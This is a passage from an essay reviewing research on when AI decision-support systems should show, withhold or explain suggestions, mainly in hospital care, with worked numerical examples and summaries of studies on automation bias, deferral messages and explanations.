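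*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, which could exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Fewer of them might then survive because they no longer get ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital would have no recent cases to learn this from.

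A prediction can cause problems even when it doesn't change the patient's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who was predicted to die, the record looks the same whether the patient would have died anyway or would have lived with treatment, so nobody can learn from it whether the prediction was right.

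Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Until such a trial has been done, a suggestion to withhold an effective treatment is a poor candidate for inclusion, however accurate the model was on past patients.

### When the question is one of values

A recommendation to end life support combines a prediction about recovery with a judgement about what that recovery would be worth to the patient. Past outcomes cannot settle the second part, as with the choice of a risky operation. Calling a treatment "futile" can hide this judgement. The 10 per cent limit in the ECMO example is a choice about how small a chance justifies using a scarce machine and risking complications, even though it looks like a medical fact.

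A system could give the estimate without a recommendation, but a family that reads "4 per cent chance of recovery" may well take it as an instruction. The estimate can also be distorted by self-fulfilling predictions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and notes that large data sets may include patients whom doctors continued to treat despite a poor prognosis. Showing how those patients fared would be more honest than showing a survival rate that includes everyone whose treatment stopped, though doctors may have continued treatment because they saw some reason for hope.

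Designers sometimes remove a whole class of suggestions because they cannot reliably filter out the bad ones. In 2018 Reuters reported that Google had stopped Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that offers to finish a user's sentence, from suggesting gendered pronouns. A Google researcher had typed that he was meeting an investor, and the feature had suggested a question about meeting "him", though nothing in the email showed whether the investor was a man. Users lost almost nothing when the pronouns were removed, since they could type the word themselves, but removing a transfusion recommendation could do much more harm if staff would miss a bleeding child without it.

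### The case against predicting people's futures

Wang and colleagues question a far larger class of software, which they call *predictive optimization*. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight closely, including the hiring platform Hirevue, COMPAS, and a tool that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They argue that the same seven faults recur throughout, and that better engineering cannot easily remove them.

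Three of these faults are the gap between predicting an outcome and improving it, the use of poor stand-ins, and the frequent use of models on people unlike those in their training data. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. A score that meant a 10 per cent risk in the original cases might mean about 1 per cent there, and the court would jail people who pose little danger. Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict such events well, because people sometimes commit crimes on impulse.

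Their argument about fairness depends on a mathematical result. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot in general wrongly flag the same share of people who would not reoffend in each. Suppose that in both groups, 60 per cent of people labelled "high risk" reoffend and 20 per cent of those labelled "low risk" do. If half of the first group reoffends, the score must label 75 of every 100 people high risk, including 30 of the 50 who would not reoffend. If 30 per cent of the second group reoffends, it labels only 25 of every 100 high risk, including 10 of the 70 who would not reoffend. Someone who would not reoffend therefore has a 60 per cent chance of being labelled high risk in the first group and a 14 per cent chance in the second, although the label implies the same risk of reoffending in both. Which kind of equality matters more is a political question that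 data cannot settle.

The remaining faults concern how people respond to the system. They may be unable to challenge it. In the Netherlands, for example, an algorithm wrongly labelled 30,000 parents as welfare fraudsters, in many cases because of incorrect data. People may also adapt to the system. The LYFT score, a proposal for allocating donated kidneys, favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. Wang and colleagues note that this would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, because a patient whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant.

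In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to show why a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they instead write that the problems with predictive optimization cause it to "fail on its own terms".

One reply is that people have the same faults. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. A judge who sets bail is also predicting the future, often from a record of arrests. A doctor's pessimistic prognosis can help bring about the outcome it predicts, even without software. Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, which weakens the case for the software but gives little reason to prefer unaided judgement.

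Wang and colleagues answer that people can at least argue about bias and values while they decide, whereas software applies one fixed idea of fairness everywhere. They also argue that a judge's intuition is not the only alternative. An agency could use simple published rules, hold a lottery among qualified applicants, or increase the supply of the scarce resource. A court could help defendants get to their hearings instead of predicting who will fail to appear. These options have problems too, since few people would accept a lottery for bail, for example. Wang and colleagues concede that a predictive system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm.

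The reply shows that a fault in the software is not enough reason to reject it, but not that adding a prediction to a judge's opinion improves the decision. The judge may end up with two sources of error. Somebody has to compare decisions made with the tool against the best available alternative, and it seems fair to ask this of the developer or agency, who have the data, rather than the defendant, who cannot choose another court.

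The argument has less force for most medical suggestions. A diagnosis concerns a patient's present condition rather than a future event, and Wang and colleagues contrast social outcomes with more predictable biological ones. They also say that their analysis applies less strongly when a person treats the score as one factor among several. The argument still applies to medicine, however. The software company Epic claimed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but an independent study in 2021 found 0.63. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of the limits of prediction, while Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a useful model can score worse because staff treat the patients it flags. The figure alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

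### Choosing the cases

A kind of suggestion that survives all these questions may still do harm on particular cases. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, work out when a system should show a suggestion and when it should withhold it. They define *human risk* as the average cost of the errors that people make on a given kind of case. The *value of information* is how much that risk falls when people see the suggestion:

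value of information = human risk without the suggestion − human risk with it

One example is software that suggests whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The figures here are invented. Every error counts as a loss of 1, so the risk is the share of cases that staff get wrong.

| X-ray | Risk without the suggestion | Risk with it | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult wrist | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
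| Adult ankle | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Child's elbow | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.07 |

With 100 X-rays of each kind, staff make 55 errors if the software never shows a suggestion and 42 if it always does. Showing suggestions for wrists and ankles but not for elbows reduces the total to 12 + 8 + 15 = 35 errors. A hospital that compared only the first two policies would miss this option and switch the software on for everything.

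Suppose that staff have time to read suggestions on only one X-ray in three. The software should then show suggestions only for wrists, which leaves 12 + 10 + 15 = 37 errors. This is only two more errors than without the limit, because nearly all of the reduction in errors came from the suggestions for wrists.

Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is to show a suggestion only if its value of information reaches a threshold. That threshold is either zero or the value that only the permitted share of cases reach, whichever is higher. In the example, the threshold is zero if there is no limit on suggestions. If the system can show them in one case in three, the threshold can be anywhere above 0.02 and up to 0.18. A system should never show suggestions that make people's decisions worse, even if it is well under its limit.

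The rule holds for any non-negative weights on errors, so a missed fracture can count for more than a false alarm, and this can reverse the answer. Suppose that 10 of the 15 errors staff make on elbows without the software are missed fractures and 5 are false alarms. With the software they make 22 errors, 3 of them missed fractures and 19 false alarms. If a missed fracture has a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1, the weighted total falls from 105 to 49, so the value of information is now +0.56 per X-ray. The software should show the suggestion even though it leads to more errors. In this example, that is true whenever a missed fracture is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

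The harm done by each kind of error also affects which cases get priority. If all the errors on wrists were false alarms, suggestions for wrists would still be worth only 0.18 each, and a hospital that can show suggestions for only one case in three should show them for elbows instead.

### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

None of these calculations uses the software's standalone accuracy. The software could be wrong in 20 of every 100 cases for both wrists and elbows, but staff might catch many of its wrist mistakes and end up with 12 errors, while accepting nearly all its elbow mistakes and adding a couple of their own. A designer who looked only at the software's error rate would treat the two alike.

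Showing suggestions only on the hardest cases does not solve the problem either. Without help, staff find wrists hardest and elbows next. If a hospital could show suggestions on only two cases in three and chose wrists and elbows, it would get 12 + 22 + 10 = 44 errors, more than if it showed every suggestion.

Giacchetta and colleagues found something similar with 1,000 real emails that people had classified as fraudulent or legitimate. People were right about 79 per cent of the time without a model's prediction and 76 per cent with it. Showing the prediction for the emails whose type was most uncertain never did better than showing no predictions. A selective policy based on the estimated value of information reached about 81 per cent when it could show the prediction for at most 30 per cent of emails. On a set of blurred images where advice usually helped, accuracy was about 77 per cent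 without advice, 85 per cent with advice on every image, and 86 per cent at best with the selective policy. The selective policy improved only slightly on the better of always or never giving advice. For emails, the gain of two percentage points is about four of the 200 test emails.

Estimating the value of information requires decisions on the same cases with and without the suggestion, along with the correct answers. One person cannot judge the same case afresh under both conditions, so the comparison needs different people who are similar on average. For the emails, earlier researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see the model's prediction or not, and each person judged 20 emails. The image data came from two separate experiments, so Giacchetta and colleagues had to assume that the participants were comparable. They offered some evidence that they were: people in one experiment were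 right 77.1 per cent of the time when the advice listed every possible answer and so gave no useful information, and people without advice in the other were right 76.5 per cent of the time.

A hospital's ordinary records would rarely be enough to tell whether suggestions help. If physicians open a suggestion only when they are unsure, the cases with suggestions will be harder, and the suggestions will look worse than they are. The hospital could avoid this by randomly showing or withholding suggestions on old X-rays whose correct answers it now knows, which would put no patient at risk. A court could not do the same for bail, because it never learns the correct answer for the defendants it jailed.

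The method also assumes that people's decisions on one case depend only on the information they see for that case. Alert fatigue breaks this assumption. Twenty weak suggestions about ankles might lead a physician to ignore the next one about a wrist, so the real value of showing the ankle suggestions could be below the 0.02 in the table. The estimate is also an average over staff, and a suggestion that helps a trainee may distract a specialist.

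Estimates will contain errors, and a policy built on them can do worse than showing nothing. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on this damage:

extra risk ≤ √B × e − t × B

Here B is the share of cases on which the system shows a suggestion, e is the typical error in the estimates (the root mean square), and t is the threshold. If the system shows suggestions on a quarter of cases, its estimates are typically off by 0.10, and the threshold is zero, the policy could add up to 0.05 to the risk, or five more errors per 100 cases. Raising the threshold to 0.20 while still showing suggestions on a quarter of cases would lower this limit to zero. A designer with rough estimates should therefore show a suggestion only where the expected benefit is large.

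### Two experiments with people

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two experiments with 545 people recruited online. Each person classified 20 emails or 20 blurred images, which required no special expertise. Some chose when to ask for the model's advice, while the learned policy determined when others saw it. Advice was available on at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items.

With images, people were right 80 per cent of the time when the policy chose and 77 per cent when they chose for themselves, a statistically significant difference. With emails, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent, which is no real difference.

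One possible reason is that people followed advice less often when they had not asked for it. On emails that the policy would have selected, 96 per cent of answers matched the advice when people had requested it, but only 85 per cent did when it appeared automatically. The advice was usually right, so ignoring it tended to cause mistakes. If the model's answer had replaced the person's whenever the policy showed it, accuracy on emails would have been 85 per cent instead of 82. But people who ask for advice presumably want to use it, so the two rates of agreement are not a clean comparison. How people react to seeing no suggestion may also matter.

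The experiments do not show that the policy's choice of cases caused the improvement on images. People who could ask for advice used about six of their 14 available requests on average, while the policy gave advice 14 times. The people who had to ask may have done worse because they saw less advice. A group that received advice on randomly chosen images would have helped to separate these explanations, but Giacchetta and colleagues compared the policy with random selection only on existing data, where the policy did better. The results are also weak evidence about professionals. A radiologist knows more about fractures than these participants knew about spotting fraud, and may be better at judging when to ask.

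## What do people do when a suggestion is withheld?

Before withholding a suggestion, a designer has to estimate how well people will do without it. Most researchers do this by simulation. They collect answers to the same cases from the model and from people working without AI, then use the person's answer wherever the model would withhold its own. This assumes that people who see "no suggestion" decide exactly as they would if they had no AI system. The value-of-information rule relies on the same assumption if its figures for unaided decisions come from people who had no system.

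### One blank among three scores

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic disease that obstructs the airways. A patient may have several of these conditions or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively), so every case called for three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to settle the correct diagnoses.

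Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six more with a model that scored how likely each condition was from 0 to 100. Three of the six came from a group in which the model had got at least one condition wrong for most patients. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see every score. For the other 134, the software replaced the inaccurate scores with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message could appear whether or not the model had scored the condition as likely, and that they should make their own assessment.

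The table gives the results for the conditions with bad scores. "Missed treatments" is the share of needed treatments that patients did not get. "Needless treatments" is the share of absent conditions that were treated anyway.

| | No AI | Bad scores shown | Bad scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
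| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding suggestions restored less than half of the treatment accuracy lost to the bad scores. The remaining gap, 55 versus 62 per cent, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Diagnostic accuracy, which Jabbour and colleagues had chosen as their main outcome before collecting data, almost fully recovered. A hospital that looked only at diagnostic accuracy would conclude that the simulations were right.

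Hiding wrong scores helped only patients who did not have the condition. When a patient had the condition, a wrong score indicated that it was unlikely, and clinicians missed 41 per cent of treatments when they saw that score and 42 per cent when it was hidden.

This matters more when missing a treatment is worse than giving a needless one, as Jabbour and colleagues think it may be in respiratory failure. Suppose that 100 patients have a condition and 100 do not, and that each missed treatment counts as 10 points of harm and each needless one as 1. Showing the bad scores then results in 41 × 10 + 55 = 465 points. A simulation based on the clinicians' unaided decisions would predict that withholding the scores lowers the total to 31 × 10 + 40 = 350, but the measured total is 42 × 10 + 41 = 461. The measured improvement is 4 points instead of the predicted 115, and the estimates are too imprecise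 to be sure that there was any improvement.

### Why a blank can look like a "no"

A clinician treating a breathless patient might see a screen that shows a score of 85 for heart failure, a score of 20 for COPD, and a notice that the model defers on pneumonia. The clinician now has a cause for the breathlessness and a treatment for it. They may take the missing pneumonia score to mean that the model found no sign of pneumonia, and so prescribe diuretics but no antibiotics. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read a deferral this way, and add that a condition with a score may come to mind more easily than one without.

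The diagnoses fit this explanation fairly well. Clinicians who saw a blank made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones than when they worked unaided, as one would expect if they took the blank as a weak "no". The treatments fit less well, because needless treatments did not fall. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model withheld a score, so some may have hesitated to treat because they felt less certain. The study cannot separate these explanations.

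Another weakness is that the unaided cases always came first, so something about the later part of the survey could have contributed to the missed treatments. Tiredness alone seems unlikely to explain them, since the same clinicians did better in the later cases on conditions with good scores, although they had the model's help there.

The wording of the message may also have contributed. The clinicians had the final decision on every condition, whether or not they saw a score, but a message that the model "defers to you" on pneumonia could imply that the other two decisions are less fully theirs.

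This experiment also selected which scores to hide much more accurately than a real system would. Jabbour and colleagues chose 28 of the model's 135 scores to hide by comparing them with the patients' known diagnoses. About one in ten of the hidden scores was right, compared with nine in ten of those shown. They did this to study how clinicians respond to a missing score without the added effect of selection errors. A hospital's software would not have the diagnosis, so it would have to rely on something like the model's confidence, and would hide more good scores and show more bad ones.

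Good scores are worth showing because clinicians did better with them. On the conditions that the model mostly got right, treatment accuracy was 76 per cent without AI, 81 per cent when clinicians saw every score and 83 per cent when the bad scores were withheld. Across all conditions, weighted by the number of scores, accuracy was roughly 73 per cent, 75 per cent and 77 per cent respectively. Withholding bad scores was therefore about two points better than showing every score, but a system that had to predict which scores were bad could easily lose that advantage.

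### When there is only one answer to withhold

An earlier experiment found that people did better when they knew the model had withheld its answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Animals are often distant, camouflaged or half out of the frame. The model would have passed all 80 pictures to a person, and it was right about only half of them. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four messages.

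| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.)

The predictions did harm because people and the model struggled with the same pictures. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so seeing its answer raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway, and its answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. Bondi and colleagues think being told only that the model had deferred helped because people took it as a warning that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers did not record how long people spent on each picture, which would have been one way to check this explanation.

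This result may differ from the clinical one because the clinicians saw more outputs. Someone told that the model deferred on a photograph has only one question to answer and nothing else on the screen that suggests an answer, while a clinician still has two other scores that may seem to explain the illness. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments also differ in their participants, stakes and wording. Bondi and colleagues also report overall accuracy rather than missed animals and false sightings separately, so a shift like the one among the clinicians could have gone unnoticed. They doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, other uses or more expert users.

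Even with one output per case, withholding changes the mix of cases that people handle alone. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied systems that decide the easier cases and pass the rest to a person. They trained models on chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of which came from patients with a collapsed lung. Three standard methods, set to pass on a tenth of all X-rays, passed on 38 to 48 per cent of the X-rays from these patients.

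Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people sort pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. They did worse on whichever kind was more common. The researchers suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of amateurs who got no feedback. Still, a hospital could easily follow the researchers' suggestion and warn staff that the cases a system passes on may be mostly of one kind.

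### Effects on later suggestions

Withholding can also change how people treat the suggestions they do see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight questions about personal finance, such as how to invest $5,000 for three to five years. People answered, read the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group got advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four questions, chosen at random. On the last two questions, the AI advised everyone to change their answer.

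Among the 115 people who rated their own financial knowledge highest, withholding raised acceptance of this final advice from 38.2 to 53.3 per cent. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73.4 to 68.1 per cent. That fall could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses to withholding was statistically significant. People's scores on the earlier questions did not predict how withholding affected them, so confidence seems to matter here rather than skill.

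Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental burden. A confident person already has an answer, so contrary advice forces them to work out whose judgement to trust. Withholding some of the advice spares them part of that work. An unsure person finds the question itself hard, so withholding advice saves them no effort. People's later ratings match this account. On a five-point scale, confident people reported an average burden of 2.64 when they always got advice and 2.14 when they sometimes did not, while everyone else averaged 2.81 either way.

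The change over the session supports the same conclusion. When confident people who had started with a wrong answer always got advice, their acceptance fell from 57 per cent early on to 41 per cent later. When some advice was withheld, it rose from 61 to 67 per cent. The decline resembles alert fatigue, except that all the advice was sound. Withholding seems to have prevented this decline more than it increased people's willingness to accept advice.

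However, burden probably explains only a small part of the rise. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The groups also differed in other ways. When one group saw no advice, the other got a recommendation to switch even if its first answer was good. The AI therefore disagreed with people in the second group about three times on average before the final questions, compared with once in the first. Further analysis found no sign that these disagreements discouraged confident people, but only 55 of them were in the group that always got advice.

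The task limits what a hospital can learn from this experiment. Each question had two good answers, and the AI always recommended one of them, so accepting more advice could do no harm. The experiment could not test whether people would reject bad advice. It lasted about 15 minutes, used invented financial situations and measured expertise by asking people how expert they were. Withholding sound advice also immediately reduced accuracy. During the middle four questions, 83 per cent of final answers were right in the group with withholding, against 91 per cent in the other. A real system would aim to withhold bad advice, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller.

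### Designing the blank

The message should make clear that the system has made no judgement either way. It could read, "Pneumonia: no estimate. This does not mean that pneumonia is unlikely. Assess it separately." None of these experiments tested such wording, so a hospital should try it on old cases first. Clinicians in the respiratory study confirmed before they saw any blanks that a blank was not a "no", but one explanation was evidently not enough, which is a reason to repeat it beside the blank. Requiring an answer for each condition may not be enough either, because the survey already required clinicians to rate all three conditions.

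Explaining why a suggestion was withheld could help if the explanation tells the clinician what to do next, such as retaking a blurred X-ray. The message should not include the withheld prediction, since the Serengeti participants did worse when they saw both the message and the prediction. It also should not praise the suggestions that the system does show. Wolczynski and colleagues told people in the withholding group that any advice they saw was "high-confidence, high-value input", although the advice appeared at random. In a hospital, a claim like that could encourage automation bias unless someone had shown it to be true.

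Withholding all three scores whenever one is unreliable would remove the misleading contrast, but it would also hide good information. In the respiratory study, the 28 bad scores belonged to 23 patients, who also had 41 mostly correct scores. If a blank screen returned clinicians to their unaided accuracy, accuracy on the 28 conditions would rise from 55 to 62 per cent, or about two more correct decisions. On the other 41 it would fall from about 83 to 76 per cent, or about three fewer. On these rough figures, hiding only the bad scores is slightly better for accuracy, but a hospital that cares most about missed treatments might reasonably prefer the blank screen. Giacchetta and colleagues mention a system by Ma and colleagues that offers options in between. When it predicts that the person will be more reliable, it shows only its explanation or reveals its recommendation after the person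 has answered.

Whichever design a hospital chooses, it should count missed and needless treatments separately, because overall accuracy can recover while more patients go untreated. It should compare staff who see the actual message with staff who have no system and staff who see every suggestion, with the cases in random order. It should also include people who are new to such software, because a pilot limited to staff who already use it could fail to detect a rise in missed treatments. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, withholding raised missed treatments by 13 percentage points over their unaided rate, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

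## How should the evidence for a suggestion be shown?

When a system makes a suggestion, the person still has to judge whether it is right. A physician who sees only the words "transfusion recommended" can do little more than compare them with their own opinion. Designers can add at least five kinds of evidence, and each helps to catch a different error.

| Evidence | On a transfusion screen | Error it can expose |
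|---|---|---|
| Case data | The pulse, blood pressure and findings behind the estimate, with times | A loose sensor, an old reading or another patient's results |
| Reasons | The findings that raised or lowered the estimate | A suggestion that depends on something irrelevant |
| Confidence | The estimated chance that the child needs blood | Mistaking a borderline case for a clear one |
| Outside sources | The relevant passage of the hospital's protocol | A rule that does not exist or applies only to adults |
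| Past record | How often the system was right about similar children | Trusting the system with patients it often gets wrong |

One kind of evidence cannot replace another. Suppose a loose cuff gives a reading of 60 for a child whose blood pressure is really 100. The system recommends a blood transfusion with high confidence because the pressure is low, which would be a good reason if the reading were correct. Its record on similar children may also be excellent. Only seeing the reading next to the normal ones from a minute earlier would prompt a physician to check the cuff.

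Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what a transfusion display should show. Seventeen chose the recommendation, 15 the probability, and 15 the patient data behind it. Only three wanted to see how well the model performed, and three how its developers had built it. Trauma teams have little time to read, which may explain these answers. But a surgeon in the group's later experiment distrusted the recommendations partly because of not knowing how the system was trained. The information people ask for also may not be what improves their decisions.

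### Checking an answer or working it out again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the suggestion. Checking also has to take less effort than working out the answer from scratch. In the paper's clearest example, an AI system reports whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

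Some invented numbers show the benefit. Suppose that solving a maze takes 60 seconds, checking a route takes 10, and the system is right 70 per cent of the time. A person who checks first and solves the maze only when the route fails will spend an average of 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 seconds. In general, if a is the system's accuracy, checking first saves time when

time to check < a × time to solve

It also improves accuracy. If the person is right a share h of the time when working alone, and never makes a mistake in checking, the combined accuracy is

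a + (1 − a) × h

If the system is right 70 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, this gives a combined accuracy of 94 per cent. Fok and Weld give a more extreme example, in which the system labels only 10 per cent of images correctly. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone would still improve to 82 per cent. With the maze times above, though, that person would spend 64 seconds per case instead of 60.

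The formula assumes that people do as well on the cases the system gets wrong as on the rest, which was not true of the volunteers who looked for animals in the Serengeti photographs.

Most explanations do not resemble the drawn route. A common type lists the features that most influenced the model, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The list describes how the model reached its answer, but the physician still has to work out whether the child is bleeding, because pain or fear can also cause a fast pulse. Fok and Weld identify two ways such a list can mislead people. If the system is wrong for a believable reason, the list reassures them. If it is right for a bad reason, they reject a correct answer or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch.

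A list of reasons can still expose a gross error. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to disregard the diagnosis. The system's reasoning is faulty, but the patient could still have lung cancer. Similarly, if a suggested route through the maze crosses a wall, there may still be another route that works.

Fok and Weld compared 29 published results. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification, and it never clearly helped the combination outperform both. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, on judging the tone of reviews and on logic problems, don't contradict this pattern. People using AI with explanations did better than either alone, but so did people who saw only the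 AI's answer and its confidence.

This pattern is striking but not conclusive. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known, and the line between checkable and uncheckable explanations is not always obvious. For example, they count a written rationale about a long document as uncheckable in one experiment and an interactive rationale on a similar task as checkable in another. Their standard is also demanding, since an explanation could prevent some mistakes without making the person and the AI together better than the AI alone.

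Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* supports the part of the argument about effort. In it, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos discusses an experiment in which people could check an AI's reading of a passage by reading the passage themselves or by studying an explanation. Both were equally hard, so she was not surprised that people simply accepted the AI's answer.

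No explanation can fully verify a prediction about next year's crimes, but a physician can often check whether a patient has the condition an AI system suggests. A display that suggests a quick test for internal bleeding may therefore be more useful than one that describes the model's reasoning at length.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent paragraph supporting either answer to a question. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such paragraphs help. They asked 320 people online to judge from a short table of facts whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, or whether a pupil would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive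 or extremely persuasive style.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made people follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong. A further analysis, which Marusich and colleagues had not planned beforehand, suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

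More trust in a system can make people slightly more accurate without improving their judgement. Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They would gain seven correct answers and lose three. If the system were right in only 40 cases, as it might be with unfamiliar patients, they would gain four and lose six.

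In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people with more relevant experience. In their field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for new projects and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some also saw a written rationale. Those with AI were 19 per cent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but adding the rationale did not improve decisions further.

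*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later account of the research, quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales led evaluators to follow more of the AI's mistaken rejections and so turn down more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The two accounts disagree about whether evaluators with rationales did better than evaluators without AI, but in both, adding a rationale to a recommendation did not improve decisions.

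Counting how often people agree with the AI would probably miss this problem. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the company Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 per cent of the time whether or not they saw its rationale, compared with 54 per cent when they worked alone. Seeing the rationale changed which recommendations they followed. The researchers judged decisions against the opinions of four experts, who may themselves have undervalued an unusual idea. Still, a mistaken rejection is especially hard to discover later, because nobody sees what the project would have achieved.

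In a trauma room, the equivalent would be a persuasive argument against giving blood, which could increase missed transfusions.

An explanation can do harm by drawing attention away from the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eye movements of people using AI advice to plan hospital shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers concluded that people were reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. However, the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were, and three participants missed them.

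Expertise seems to offer some protection against weak explanations. Digital Health Insights describes a dermatology study in which explanations based on unclear skin features persuaded people without medical training. Clinicians were much more resistant when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement, and they more often used it to examine their reasoning. But a trainee may not have a firm judgement about an unfamiliar case to compare with the explanation.

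Explanations can also make people more likely to reject suggestions without helping them find the system's mistakes. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

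### When a citation helps

An outside source can make an answer almost as easy to check as a route drawn through a maze. Fok and Weld give the example of asking a system where Albert Einstein was born. If it answers "Ulm" and shows the relevant sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. Highlighted sentences from a film review are less conclusive evidence of the reviewer's opinion, because the rest of the review may contradict them.

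A citation in medicine usually supports only part of a suggestion. A dosing guideline can confirm a drug's maximum dose, but a trial in adults with gunshot wounds cannot show that a child who fell from a window needs blood. The physician has to check that the source exists, that it supports the claim, and that it applies to the patient. A designer can make the first two checks quick by showing the relevant sentence and its date instead of only a reference, but the third still requires medical knowledge.

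People may not have time for even a quick check. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier work in which physicians saw published studies that supported or contradicted a suggestion. Emergency physicians doubted that they would have time to engage with the studies. Marusich and colleagues note that citing information from experts can reduce people's mistrust of AI. This helps if the citation is sound, but it also creates a risk that they do not identify, because a reader who never opens the citation becomes more confident without seeing any evidence. Neither paper tested whether people notice when a citation does not support the suggestion, and a hospital should test this before relying on citations as a safeguard.

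### Confidence and past performance

Suppose a system estimates that each of ten injured children has an 80 per cent chance of needing blood. If the system is calibrated, about eight will need blood. If only five do, the system is overconfident, and a physician who trusts its estimate will order blood too readily.

Ten cases are too few to judge calibration, however. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer of the ten children will need blood. The average can also hide errors in both directions. Suppose that three of five toddlers and all five teenagers need blood. The system looks calibrated overall, but 80 per cent was too high for the toddlers and too low for the teenagers. With so few children this could easily be chance, but the same pattern in several hundred would be a reason to show confidence and past performance separately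 by age.

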